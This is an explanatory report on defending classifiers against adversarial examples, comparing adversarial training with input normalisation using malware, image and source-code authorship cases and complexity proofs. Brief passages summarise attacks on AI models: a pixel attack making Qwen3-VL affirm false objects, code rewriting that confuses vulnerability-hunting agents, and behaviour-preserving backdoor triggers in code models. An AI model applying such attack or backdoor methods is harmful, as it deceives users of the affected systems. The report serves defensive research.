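# Adversarial training and input normalisation: when each defence is the better choice, and how each loses accuracy or robustness

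## The two defences and how they are judged

A classifier is a program that assigns labels to inputs, such as "cat" to a photograph, "malicious" to a piece of software, or a programmer's name to a source file. Classifiers that learn from data can be very accurate on ordinary inputs and still mislabel adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered, within some limits, to cause mistakes. Adversarial training and input normalisation are two defences against these attacks. In adversarial training, the developer searches for damaging alterations of each training input and trains the classifier to label them correctly. In input normalisation, the developer converts every input to a standard form before the classifier receives it, so that altered and unaltered versions look alike.

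In this report, "normalisation" means a defence that aims to make two different inputs identical. It does not mean batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a neural network, or feature scaling, which brings input variables to a common range.

The best-known adversarial example is a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed its pixel values by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, far too little for a person to notice. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled the original a panda and the altered copy, with high confidence, a gibbon. Newer systems have the same weakness. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, used full access to the internals of Qwen3-VL, a model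 that answers questions about pictures, to attack it with changes of at most 4/255 per pixel, or 1.6 per cent of the intensity range. The attack succeeded completely on 38 per cent of their image pairs, meaning that the model named the false object, confirmed that it was there and denied that the real one was.

A programmer can rewrite a whole program without changing what it does, so an attacker's alterations to code can be large and easy to see. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measured how such rewriting affects AI agents that search code for security holes. The study used 21 kinds of rewriting drawn from everyday edits in real software projects, and the agents' mean success rate fell from 32.8 to 19.1 per cent. In the networking library Mongoose, an agent found a hole in one version and missed it in the next, which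 differed only in having two function calls in separate files. The roles are reversed in this study, because the person who rewrites the code is protecting it and the model works for the attacker. The task is also a search rather than a choice of label, but the models show the same sensitivity to form.

Normalisation is the older of the two defences. Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, used it to remove ambiguities from network traffic before a monitor inspected it, and Christodorescu, Kinder and colleagues (2005), in *Malware normalization*, applied it to disguised malware. Adversarial training came with deep learning, after Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that barely perceptible changes mislead deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial training practical. On handwritten digits,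 it cut a network's error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent, though only against the fast attack they had also used in training.

### What the attacker may do

An attack is only meaningful if there is a limit on how much the attacker can change the image. Without one, the attacker could replace the panda photo with a photo of a gibbon, and "gibbon" would be the correct label.

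The most direct comparison of the two defences states this limit as a list of permitted steps. It exists in two versions. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness against Relational Adversary*, tested the defences on malware and images; Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues, in *Robust Learning against Relational Adversaries*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2022, kept the malware and replaced the images with source code. In both, the list is a *relation* $R$, a set of pairs $(x, z)$. Each pair means that the attacker may turn $x$ into $z$ in one step, written $x \to_R z$. The attacker may also chain steps. Write $x \to_R^* z$ if $z$ is $x$ itself, or if some sequence $x = z_0 \to_R z_1 \to_R \dots \to_R z_k = z$ leads from one to the other. The *feasible set* of $x$ is then everything the attacker can reach from it:

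$$T(x) = \{z : x \to_R^* z\}$$

One permitted step turns the for loop in a short C++ program $p_0$ into a while loop, which gives $p_1$. A second step then replaces the output command printf with cout, which gives $p_2$, and a third replaces 0 and 1 with false and true, which gives $p_3$. All four programs do the same thing. The relation does not have to include the pair $(p_0, p_3)$, because the chain already puts $p_3$ into $T(p_0)$. With only these three pairs, $T(p_0)$ has four members and $T(p_3)$ has one, because the chain runs one way. If the relation also includes the reverse steps, such as while to for, all four programs share the same feasible set.

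A change is *reversible* if other permitted changes can undo it. Inputs that the attacker can turn into one another form an *equivalence group*, and the version that a normaliser picks to represent the group is its *normal form*. Some changes are not reversible. For example, in the malware experiments of Wang and colleagues, the attacker may add calls to system functions that the program does not need, but may not simply delete calls.

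For images, the limit on the attacker is usually a distance. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, let the attacker change each pixel value by at most $\epsilon$, so $T(x)$ contains every image $z$ with $\max_i |z_i - x_i| \le \epsilon$. The attacker cannot exceed this limit by chaining changes, because $\epsilon$ is always measured from the original image. If it were measured from each altered copy instead, the attacker could eventually reach any image.

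Both defences require the defender to know what changes the attacker can make. Wang and colleagues accept this requirement because nobody can formally evaluate a defence against an unknown set of feasible changes. That is true, but the defender's list may still be incomplete. A list of changes is also not enough to undo them. Zhu and colleagues told one agent (GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the coding tool Codex) which kind of rewriting they had applied, so that it could try to reverse the changes. The agent regained an average of 25.9 percentage points of success against mechanical rewrites of the sort found in earlier research, such as renamed variables and dead code, but only 3.5 points against the rewrites from real projects.

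### Four measures

Let $f$ be the classifier, let $(x, y)$ be a randomly drawn input with its correct label, and let $A$ be a particular attack, which picks some altered version $A(x)$ from $T(x)$. Four quantities matter:

- Clean accuracy: $\Pr[f(x) = y]$
- Robustness: $\Pr[f(z) = f(x) \text{ for all } z \in T(x)]$
- Robust accuracy: $\Pr[f(z) = y \text{ for all } z \in T(x)]$
- Attack accuracy: $\Pr[f(A(x)) = y]$

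Robustness measures how often the prediction stays the same across the feasible set, whether or not it is correct. Robust accuracy counts only the cases where the prediction stays the same and is correct. Since $x$ belongs to its own feasible set, robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy or robustness.

Suppose a classifier labels 90 out of 100 programs correctly. For 70 of those 90, no permitted rewriting changes the label, and for each of the other 20, at least one does. Of the ten programs it mislabels, five keep the same wrong label whatever the attacker does. Clean accuracy is then 90 per cent, robustness 75 per cent and robust accuracy 70 per cent. If an attacker leaves the ten errors alone and finds a working rewriting for only 12 of the 20 vulnerable programs, attack accuracy is 78 per cent, eight points above the robust accuracy it is supposed to estimate.

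Checking every member of the feasible set is generally computationally intractable, according to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), so researchers run an attack and report the accuracy that remains. This gives an upper bound on robustness, because a better attack might succeed where this one failed. Running many attacks can still overstate robustness if a table reports each one in its own row, a problem that *New CleverHans Feature* (2018) addresses. For example, if ten attacks each fool the classifier on a different tenth of the inputs, every row shows 90 per cent accuracy, but an attacker who picks the right attack for each input can fool it on every input. The remedy is to count an input as safe only if it survives all of the attacks.

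The choice of attack matters even more than the number. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a history of defences that did well against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones. It calls for tests with *adaptive attacks*, which an attacker designs with full knowledge of the defence. If the defence is normalisation, the attacker also runs the normaliser and uses its output to plan each step.

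High robustness is not useful without accuracy. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a constant classifier, which returns the same label for every input. Its robustness is 100 per cent because no alteration can change its prediction. But on their source-code dataset, which has eight files from each of 204 programmers, a classifier that always names the same programmer is right once in 204 times, so its clean accuracy and robust accuracy are both about 0.5 per cent. A normaliser that maps every input to the same normal form has the same effect, because the classifier behind it always receives the same input.

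Clean accuracy also matters because most inputs may come from people who are not attacking the model. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) reports results on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Average clean accuracy was 94.02 per cent for 12 undefended models and 87.72 per cent for 66 defended ones. The two groups differ in more than their defences, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much accuracy is lost by adding a defence.

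Robust accuracy assumes that the altered input has the same correct label as the original. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) separates three definitions of a successful adversarial example $x'$, which compare the new prediction $f(x')$ with the old prediction (as in robustness), the correct label of the original (as in robust accuracy), or the correct label of $x'$ itself. The three agree when the classifier was right about the original and the alteration doesn't change the correct label. They can differ if, for example, the attacker may shift the colours of a photograph and the classifier has to tell lemons from limes. A classifier that calls a green-tinted lemon a lime then loses robust accuracy, even though its answer is arguably right. Comparing $f(x')$ with the correct label of $x'$ would avoid this problem, but *Statistically Robust Neural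 Network Classification* (2019) points out that this usually can't be measured, because altered inputs have no labels of their own. Published figures for robust accuracy are therefore meaningful only to the extent that the permitted changes preserve the correct label.

### Three training objectives

Training here means choosing $f$ to make a total loss small, where the loss $\ell$ grows as a prediction gets worse. The defences differ in which version of the input they use to compute that loss. In the table, $N$ is the normaliser and each sum runs over the training pairs $(x, y)$.

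| | Training minimises | In use, the classifier receives |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | $\sum \ell(f(x), y)$ | $x$ |
| Input normalisation | $\sum \ell(f(N(x)), y)$ | $N(x)$ |
| Adversarial training | $\sum \max_{z \in T(x)} \ell(f(z), y)$ | $x$ |

Suppose that Ana always writes for loops, Boris always writes while loops, and a classifier has to tell their files apart. After ordinary training, it will probably rely on the loops, and an attacker can then pass off Ana's work as Boris's by rewriting her for loops as while loops. A normaliser that turns every for loop into a while loop removes this clue from both programmers' files, in training and in use, so the classifier must rely on other differences. Adversarial training leaves the for loops in the data. The *inner search*, the step that looks for the version of $x$ with the highest loss (the "max" in the table), finds the while-loop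 version of Ana's file, and the loss stays high until the classifier labels that version "Ana" as well. Both defences discourage the classifier from relying on the loops, but only normalisation removes that information from the data.

An adversarially trained classifier takes each input as it comes, altered or not, whereas a normalising system must run $N$ on every input. The normalising system must also be trained on normal forms, because a normal form need not resemble the original. Christodorescu, Jha and colleagues describe this problem in *Software Transformations to Improve Malware Detection* (2007). In one example, a malware author hides an instruction that adds 1 to a number among additions and subtractions that cancel out. A tool that strips such padding might leave "add 2, subtract 1" instead of "add 1". They therefore made the tool choose consistently, and required that the virus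 scanner's search patterns come from cleaned-up programs. With the padding removed, the detection rate of one commercial scanner, Sophos Anti-Virus, rose from 7.5 to 100 per cent on viruses disguised in this way.

The two objectives also give different guarantees. Mądry and colleagues observe that if adversarial training brings the maximum loss close to zero, no permitted alteration fools the classifier. But this requires the true maximum to be that small, and the inner search takes a lot of computation and may miss it. The guarantee also covers only the inputs on which the loss is that small, and the loss may be larger on new inputs. Normalisation needs no such search. If an altered input $z$ has the same normal form as the original $x$, then $f(N(z)) = f(N(x))$ no matter how well $f$ has learned, but merging the two inputs can reduce accuracy if they need different labels.

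## How normalisation makes predictions robust

If an altered input has the same normal form as the original, the classifier receives identical data both times and must return the same label, whether that label is right or wrong. This holds for any classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input, whether it is a neural network, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) or a set of hand-written rules. Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who can read all of the classifier's parameters and knows about the normaliser, but even this attacker cannot change the prediction without changing the normal form.

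### Which inputs should share a normal form

The protection depends entirely on which inputs the normaliser $N$ merges. Write $S_N(x)$ for the inputs that have the same normal form as $x$:

$$S_N(x) = \{z : N(z) = N(x)\}$$

For the prediction at $x$ to be safe, $S_N(x)$ should cover the whole feasible set $T(x)$. For accuracy, it should contain as little else as possible, because the classifier must give every input in $S_N(x)$ the same label. Either requirement is easy to meet alone. Mapping every input to the same form meets the first, and leaving every input unchanged meets the second.

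Walenstein, Mathur and colleagues (2006), in *Normalizing Metamorphic Malware Using Term Rewriting*, set much the same two requirements for normalising viruses that rewrite their own code as they spread. They call a normaliser "perfect" if it converts every variant of a virus to one form and converts no other program to that form. Such a normaliser would be useful against W32.Evol, the virus they studied, because they estimated that one copy could produce at least $10^{686}$ different direct offspring, too many for a scanner to hold a separate search pattern for each.

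Wang and colleagues meet both demands, as far as the attacker's changes allow, by merging the inputs within each equivalence group. Two inputs $x$ and $z$ belong to the same group exactly when $x \to_R^* z$ and $z \to_R^* x$. An input with no such partner forms its own group. Because the attacker can chain changes, if $x$ and $z$ are interchangeable, and so are $z$ and $w$, then so are $x$ and $w$. Groups therefore never overlap. The normaliser picks one fixed member of each group and returns it for every input in that group.

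The four programs $p_0$ to $p_3$ from the previous section differ in their loop, their output command and their way of writing true and false. If the attacker only has the three forward steps, no program can be changed back into an earlier one, so each forms its own group. The normaliser then changes nothing, and the attacker can still exploit the difference between $p_0$ and $p_3$. If the attacker also has the reverse steps, the four programs form a single group, which is also the feasible set of each program. In general, when every permitted change is reversible, the group $S_N(x)$ is the same as the feasible set $T(x)$. When some changes are one-way, the feasible set can extend beyond the group, and the guarantee only covers the part inside the group. A defender could also merge inputs linked by one-way changes, but that can force one label on inputs that need different ones.

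Merging a group of inputs takes information away from the classifier. But a classifier that uses this information to label two members of the group differently is not robust at either, since the attacker can turn each into the other.

A normaliser can use any rule to pick a group's normal form, provided the rule picks the same member whichever one it starts from. Wang and colleagues use this to compare how hard the two defences are. If all changes are reversible, every member of a group has the same most damaging version, so that version could serve as the normal form. In theory, then, normalising is no harder than a perfect inner search in adversarial training. Choosing the normal form this way wouldn't work in practice, because finding the most damaging version requires the correct label, which a deployed system doesn't have.

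### Lowering a score step by step

A normaliser could in principle list the whole group and return, say, the first member in alphabetical order. This quickly becomes impractical for programs. A file with ten loops, each of which could be a for loop or a while loop, has 1,024 versions even if the attacker changes nothing else.

Wang and colleagues therefore give each program a score and try to lower it. The score is the total count of 16 kinds of syntactic feature, among them for loops, input and output commands in the style of the older language C (such as printf), Boolean values written as words, user-defined type names, and unused variables and functions. For each kind, the normaliser has a change that removes instances of it. It keeps the change from for to while, for example, and leaves out the change from while to for, which would raise the score. The procedure is then short:

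1. Look for a place in the program where one of the score-lowering changes applies.
2. Make the change.
3. Repeat until no such change applies anywhere, and return the result.

Normalisation has to stop, because the score is a whole number that cannot fall below zero and every step lowers it by at least one. A program with score $\lambda$ therefore needs at most $\lambda$ steps. For example, a file whose only counted features are 12 for loops, 20 printf commands and 5 Boolean words needs at most 37. If the normaliser could apply changes in both directions, it might convert the same loop back and forth forever.

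Let $p_0$ be the following piece of C++, which searches the list `a` for the number `k` and prints 1 if it finds it and 0 if it doesn't:

```cpp
bool found = 0;
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
    if (a[i] == k) { found = 1; }
}
printf("%d", found);
```

To keep the example small, let the score count only for loops, printf commands and the words "true" and "false". The attacker's chain then produces these scores:

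| Version | Loop | Output | Boolean values | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p_0$ | for | printf | 0, 1 | 2 |
| $p_1$ | while | printf | 0, 1 | 1 |
| $p_2$ | while | cout | 0, 1 | 0 |
| $p_3$ | while | cout | false, true | 2 |

The normal form is $p_2$, a version from the middle of the chain:

```cpp
bool found = 0;
int i = 0;
while (i < n) {
    if (a[i] == k) { found = 1; }
    i++;
}
cout << found;
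```

The normaliser turns $p_0$ into $p_2$ by making the same two changes that the attacker made first, and turns $p_3$ into $p_2$ by undoing the attacker's last change. A version with a for loop, printf and the words "false" and "true" has a score of 4 and also ends at $p_2$. The three kinds of change affect different parts of the code, so their order doesn't matter, and all eight combinations of loop, output and Boolean style reach the same form.

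Wang and colleagues also require the attacker's list to contain a change that undoes each change the normaliser makes. This keeps the result inside the original group, because the attacker could get from $p_0$ to its normal form and back. Suppose instead that the attacker can delete an unused variable but cannot insert one. A file with such a variable and the same file without it are then in different groups. A normaliser that deletes unused variables still protects the first file, since both versions end in the same form. But it also discards a clue that the attacker could not have planted, because any file with an unused variable must have had it from the start.

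The paper's list of changes does not fully meet this requirement, because three of its steps have no opposite step. These steps delete unused code, promote number types to larger ones (such as int to long) and add an explicit return statement to a program's main function. The normaliser uses all three, so it merges somewhat more than the definition of a group allows, but this does not weaken the protection.

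### Reaching the same form from every version

Requiring each change to lower the score ensures that the normaliser stops, but not that it reaches the same form for every member of a group. Suppose the score counted for loops and pairs of braces. A for loop that repeats a single command needs no braces, but the equivalent while loop normally does, because its body must also contain the command that advances the counter. Changing the for loop into the while loop would remove a for loop and add a pair of braces, so the score would stay the same. The normaliser would therefore change neither version, and two interchangeable programs would keep different forms.

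The order of the steps can cause the same problem. Walenstein and colleagues found examples in W32.Evol, after reversing its rewriting rules so that each one made the code shorter, or at least moved it earlier in a fixed ordering. For example, a program might put 4 into eax (a storage slot in the processor), push the content of eax onto the stack (a pile of stored values), and then put 9 into eax, which nothing later in the program reads. One rule shortens "put 4 into eax, push eax" to "push 4". Another deletes an instruction that sets eax immediately after "push eax", because the new value is never used. If the normaliser applies the deletion rule first, only "push 4" remains. If it applies the shortening rule first, the result is "push 4, put 9 into eax", and the deletion rule no longer applies because "push eax" is gone.

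Computer scientists call a set of rules *confluent* if such forks always lead back to a common result. The usual repair is to add a rule for each fork that doesn't. Here, the new rule deletes an instruction that sets eax if it follows a push of a constant, such as "push 4". Standard software can search for the missing rules, but it may never finish, because each new rule can create new forks.

Walenstein and colleagues tested how much this matters on 26 variants of the virus from six generations. The code had grown from 2,182 lines in the starting copy to an average of 8,455 in the sixth generation. With 55 reversed rules and no repair, their normaliser cut the sixth-generation copies to about 2,204 lines, of which 37 on average did not match the normal form of the starting copy. The forms were more than 98 per cent alike. That may be enough for a scanner that tolerates small differences,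 but not for the guarantee, because a classifier can give different labels to two slightly different inputs. After the researchers added the missing rules by hand, all the variants normalised to the same 2,166-line form.

Even this single form was not quite faithful to the virus, because the prototype applied a rule wrongly in three places. Some of the rules are valid only if the program no longer needs the value in a register such as eax, and the prototype did not check this. A normaliser with this fault could in principle reduce the virus and a harmless program to the same form, though the researchers consider it very unlikely that anyone's computer holds a harmless program so close to W32.Evol.

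Reducing the number of versions of a program, even greatly, does not protect a classifier as well as reducing them to a single form. Walenstein and colleagues report that an earlier normaliser for C programs, by Lakhotia and Mohammed, reduced the space of possible variants from $10^{183}$ to $10^{20}$. An attacker needs only one of the remaining $10^{20}$ to fool the classifier. The score-lowering normaliser of Wang and colleagues is also approximate. In their authorship experiments, attacks limited to changes on the normaliser's list still pushed accuracy four to eight points below clean accuracy. Accuracy would not have dropped if every altered file had shared the normal form of its original.

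### Merging interchangeable calls

For some inputs, the normaliser doesn't need to search. In their malware experiments, Wang and colleagues describe each Windows program by 22,761 yes-or-no features. Each feature records whether the program uses a particular API call, which is a request to a ready-made function in the operating system or a shared library. Many of these functions do the same job, so a malware author can replace one with another, or use several together, without changing what the program does.

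Let $U$ be a set of interchangeable calls. Two feature lists $x$ and $z$ are equivalent if they agree on every call outside $U$ and

$$\bigvee_{i \in U} x_i = \bigvee_{i \in U} z_i$$

where $\bigvee$ is the logical OR, which is 1 if at least one of the features is 1. The normaliser replaces all the features in $U$ with this one value. The classifier can still tell whether the program does the job, but not which function it uses. In a set of 23 interchangeable calls, there are 8,388,607 ways of using at least one, and the normaliser turns all of them into a single 1. It does so in one pass, with no score, no order of steps and no risk of stopping too early.

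The difficult part is deciding which calls are interchangeable. Wang and colleagues used four patterns in function names to decide which functions to merge. They merged functions with the same name in different libraries, such as memcpy, which copies memory and is available to Windows programs in crtdll.dll, msvcr90.dll and several other libraries. They also merged functions whose names differ only by the ending "Ex" (an extended version), "A" or "W" (versions for different kinds of text character), or "_s" (a secured version). This produced about 2,000 sets, of which about 500 have more than two members and the largest has 23.

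These patterns are sensible, but they don't prove equivalence. An extended function may do things the plain one cannot. A programmer can then replace the plain function with the extended one, but not always the reverse, so merging the two treats a one-way change as reversible.

### When merging lets a simpler model succeed

Merging can also reduce how complex the classifier needs to be. Wang and colleagues prove this with an example of five yes-or-no features, $x_1, x_1', x_2, x_3$ and $x_4$, in which $x_1$ and $x_1'$ stand for interchangeable calls. The correct label is 1 if at least one of these conditions holds, and 0 otherwise:

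- $x_2$ and $x_3$ are both present
- $x_2$ is present together with $x_1$ or $x_1'$
- $x_3$ and $x_4$ are both present together with $x_1$ or $x_1'$

A linear model gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights of the features that are present, adds a constant $b$ (the bias), and predicts 1 if the total is positive. No linear model can label all the raw inputs correctly, and four of them are enough to show it:

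| Features present | Correct label | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| $x_2, x_4$ | 0 | $w_2 + w_4 + b < 0$ |
| $x_1', x_2$ | 1 | $w_1' + w_2 + b > 0$ |
| $x_1, x_1', x_3$ | 0 | $w_1 + w_1' + w_3 + b < 0$ |
| $x_1, x_3, x_4$ | 1 | $w_1 + w_3 + w_4 + b > 0$ |

The top two rows differ only in that $w_4$ replaces $w_1'$, so together they require $w_1' > w_4$. The bottom two rows differ in the same way but have the labels reversed, so they require $w_1' < w_4$. No weights can satisfy both inequalities. The conflict arises because a linear model adds the weights of $x_1$ and $x_1'$ when both are present, even though having both should affect the label no more than having one.

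Now merge the pair into a single feature $u = x_1 \vee x_1'$. The weights 0.4 for $u$, 0.7 for $x_2$, 0.5 for $x_3$ and 0.2 for $x_4$, with a bias of $-1$, label every input correctly. There are 16 possible inputs, but seven checks are enough:

| Features present | Correct label | Total |
|---|---|---|
| $u, x_2$ | 1 | $0.4 + 0.7 - 1 = 0.1$ |
| $x_2, x_3$ | 1 | $0.7 + 0.5 - 1 = 0.2$ |
| $u, x_3, x_4$ | 1 | $0.4 + 0.5 + 0.2 - 1 = 0.1$ |
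| $x_2, x_4$ | 0 | $0.7 + 0.2 - 1 = -0.1$ |
| $u, x_3$ | 0 | $0.4 + 0.5 - 1 = -0.1$ |
| $x_3, x_4$ | 0 | $0.5 + 0.2 - 1 = -0.3$ |
| $u, x_4$ | 0 | $0.4 + 0.2 - 1 = -0.4$ |

All the weights are positive, so adding a feature can only raise the total. Every input with label 1 contains one of the three combinations at the top, so its total is at least 0.1. Every input with label 0 contains only features from one of the four combinations at the bottom, so its total is at most $-0.1$.

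The failure on raw inputs may not show up until somebody attacks. Suppose that ordinary programs use $x_1$ but never $x_1'$. The same weights then classify all of them perfectly without merging, whatever the weight of $x_1'$. Once an attacker uses $x_1'$, its weight must be above 0.3 to classify the input with $x_1'$ and $x_2$ correctly, but below 0.1 for the input with $x_1$, $x_1'$ and $x_3$. Adversarial training would find these inputs but could not fix the linear model, since no other choice of weights works either.

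A larger model can avoid the problem by learning the OR. The malware detectors in the experiments were neural networks with three hidden layers of 300 units each, which is easily large enough to do so. The example therefore proves that merging can make a simpler model sufficient, but not that this happens often in practice.

### What the guarantee assumes

The defender has to write the attacker's changes down as rules, which usually takes expert work. Walenstein and colleagues derived theirs by reading the virus's code and occasionally following it in a debugger. They concede that the method cannot be expected to catch a virus with an unknown rewriting engine, but argue that good engines are hard to write, so virus authors reuse them and few new ones appear in a year. They add that ordinary virus scanners cannot recognise new malware either, but are still useful if their makers update them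 often.

The normaliser must also reduce every version the attacker can produce to the same form. Merging by OR does this for substitutions within the chosen sets of calls. If rules are applied one after another, someone has to check for forks and repair them. Even an exact equivalence-group normaliser fails to meet the condition where one-way changes lead out of the group.

Finally, the attacker must have no changes outside the list. For programs, the defender cannot ensure this by listing every change that preserves behaviour. Horlboge, Quiring and colleagues (2024) show why in *I still know it's you!*, which proves that no method can perfectly anonymise all source code. If a tool could rewrite any program without changing its behaviour, and always gave two programs with the same behaviour the same text, anyone could check whether two programs behave alike by running the tool on both and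 comparing the results. No algorithm can do this for all pairs of programs, so no such tool can exist, and an exact normaliser for code can cover only a limited set of changes.

Defenders may also choose not to normalise some changes. The authorship attack that Wang and colleagues defend against uses 42 kinds of change, and their normaliser covers 35. They leave out copying a function's commands into the place that calls it, because normalising this change can break other files that use the function. They also leave out renaming variables and functions to match a different programmer's habits, because normalising names could hide who really wrote the code. Horlboge and colleagues' normaliser for C programs does replace names, but they aim to protect programmers from identification, so removing this clue helps them.

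Evidence from backdoor attacks, a related kind of attack, suggests that normalisation gives partial protection at best when its list of transformations only partly matches the attacker's. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants training examples that contain a hidden pattern, the trigger, so that the finished model responds to that pattern. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) tested triggers made of code changes that preserve behaviour. Imposing a uniform style on all the code before training had very limited success against them. According to the paper, this defence would probably help only partly when the imposed style overlaps with part of the trigger.

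## How adversarial training works and what it costs

Adversarial training needs no normal form, only a way to generate altered inputs and measure the classifier's loss on them. Finding the most damaging inputs is difficult because the search has to run repeatedly as the classifier changes during training.

### One training step

Write $f_\theta$ for a classifier with parameters $\theta$, the numbers that training adjusts. One step of adversarial training has three parts:

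1. Take a batch of $B$ training inputs $x_1, \dots, x_B$ with their correct labels $y_1, \dots, y_B$.
2. Hold $\theta$ fixed and search each feasible set $T(x_i)$ for the version $z_i^*$ with the highest loss.
3. Change $\theta$ slightly, so that the loss on these versions falls.

*Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) gives a formula for the third part, which in the notation used here is:

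$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(f_\theta(z_i^*), y_i)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases, and $\eta$ sets the size of the change. Ordinary training uses the same formula with $x_i$ in place of $z_i^*$.

The search has to start again for each batch because the most damaging version depends on the classifier's current parameters. Early in training, it might be the version of Ana's file with while loops. Once the classifier labels that version correctly, one with a different output command might do more damage, and the next search should find it.

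Lowering the loss at $z_i^*$ might not lower the maximum over the whole feasible set, since another version could become the worst one. Mądry and colleagues justify the step with Danskin's theorem, which states that, for a smooth loss, the gradient at the exact maximum gives a direction that reduces the maximum. In practice, neither condition quite holds, because common neural networks have kinks in their loss and the search finds only an approximate maximum. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily during training.

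### Projected gradient descent on pixels

For images, the search can use a second gradient, taken with respect to the pixels instead of the parameters. It shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss. One forward and one backward pass through the network compute it for all pixels at once.

The fast method of Goodfellow and colleagues moves every pixel value by the full limit $\epsilon$ in that direction and stops. Projected gradient descent takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each one:

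$$z^{t+1} = \Pi_{T(x)}\left(z^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sgn}\, \nabla_z\, \ell(f_\theta(z^t), y)\right)$$

Here sgn keeps only the sign of each entry, and the projection $\Pi_{T(x)}$ moves any value that has left the permitted range back to its edge. (The method climbs the loss, despite its name. It is descent on the negative loss.)

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues allowed each pixel value to change by up to 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. They trained with a search of seven steps of size 2, starting from a random point within that limit. A pixel value of 120 can therefore end up anywhere from 112 to 128. If the search starts at 117 and the gradient stays positive, the value goes through 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127. The sixth step would take it to 129, so the projection sets it to 128, where it stays. If the gradient changes sign along the way, the value moves back down, which can't happen with a single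 large step.

The loss of a neural network has many local peaks, and a search like this could get stuck on a poor one. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of five images. The searches ended at peaks that were far apart but had nearly the same loss. One run per image therefore seems to be enough for training, especially as each image gets a new random start the next time it comes up. All the runs could still have missed an isolated, much higher peak. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, accordingly count adversarial training among the defences without a formal guarantee.

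### Searching among programs and sentences

The yes-or-no features in Wang and colleagues' malware data can't be changed by small amounts the way pixels can. The gradient might show that the loss would rise if the feature for a particular call went from 0 to 0.1, but a program either uses the call or doesn't.

Rounding to 0 or 1 doesn't solve the problem, because the resulting list of features may not belong to any working program. Changing a 0 to a 1 means adding real code, and changing a 1 to a 0 may mean removing something the malware needs. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on Android malware detectors, describes this as the inverse mapping problem, in which the step from program to features is neither invertible nor differentiable. Attacks on real programs therefore edit the program itself, for example by transplanting code from harmless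 apps. Text poses a similar problem, because no word is a small fraction of the way from "good" to "bad", and a substitute has to leave the sentence readable with its meaning intact.

Gradients can still help to rank the permitted changes. One of the attacks by Wang and colleagues estimates how much a change from $x$ to $z$ would raise the loss by

$$\sum_i g_i (z_i - x_i)$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient for feature $i$. Suppose the gradient is $-0.3$ for a call that the program uses and $0.5$ for an interchangeable call that it doesn't. Swapping them gives an estimated rise of $(-0.3)(-1) + (0.5)(1) = 0.8$. The attack applies the most promising changes, recomputes the gradient and repeats. Ten rounds of ten changes were enough to get past an undefended detector. The estimate is only reliable for small changes, though, and switching a feature on or off is the largest change it can undergo.

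For source code, Wang and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which tries sequences of rewrites and spends more effort on the promising ones. Each attempt rewrites the file, and each adversarial example must also pass a validity check. Both steps run on CPUs, not on the GPUs that make pixel searches fast.

The number of candidates also grows quickly. A program with $n$ calls, each with $k$ interchangeable forms, has $k^n$ versions. With three forms per call, 20 calls give about 3.5 billion versions, which would take 40 days to test at 1,000 per second. Testing every version of a 30-call program at that rate would take about 6,500 years. A search that changes one call at a time tries only 40 alternatives per round for the 20-call program, but it can miss changes that mislead the model only when combined.

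A search can be manageable even with a huge number of candidates. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and a limit of 8 leaves up to 17 options for each, or about $10^{3780}$ images in total. Projected gradient descent can search them effectively because each gradient gives a useful direction for all 3,072 values at once. Program searches are harder despite having fewer candidates, because they have much less guidance.

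### How hard the search can be in theory

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, prove that attacking a classifier with bounded changes is NP-hard when the classifier is built from ReLU units, common components that output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and no known algorithm solves all cases of one in reasonable time.

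The proof uses the fact that such networks can compute logical formulas. For example, $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2 - x_3)$ acts as a logical OR, because it is 0 if all three inputs are 0 and 1 if at least one of them is 1. Suppose a network computes a long formula and the original input makes the formula false. An adversarial example then exists if and only if some other input makes the formula true, and deciding whether a formula can be true is a standard NP-hard problem. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired gaps in the 2017 proof that Wang and colleagues cite for a result of this kind, and showed that a single hidden layer is enough to make the problem NP-hard.

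Chained changes make the inner search harder still, at least in theory. Wang and colleagues prove that it is then PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE, the class of those problems, contains all of NP, and most researchers believe it is larger.

Their proof starts from *reachability*, the question of whether a system that follows given rules can get from a starting state to a state with some property:

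1. Treat the starting state as the input $x$ and the rules as the attacker's permitted changes. The feasible set $T(x)$ then contains every state the system can reach.
2. Let the loss be 1 on states with the property and 0 on all others.
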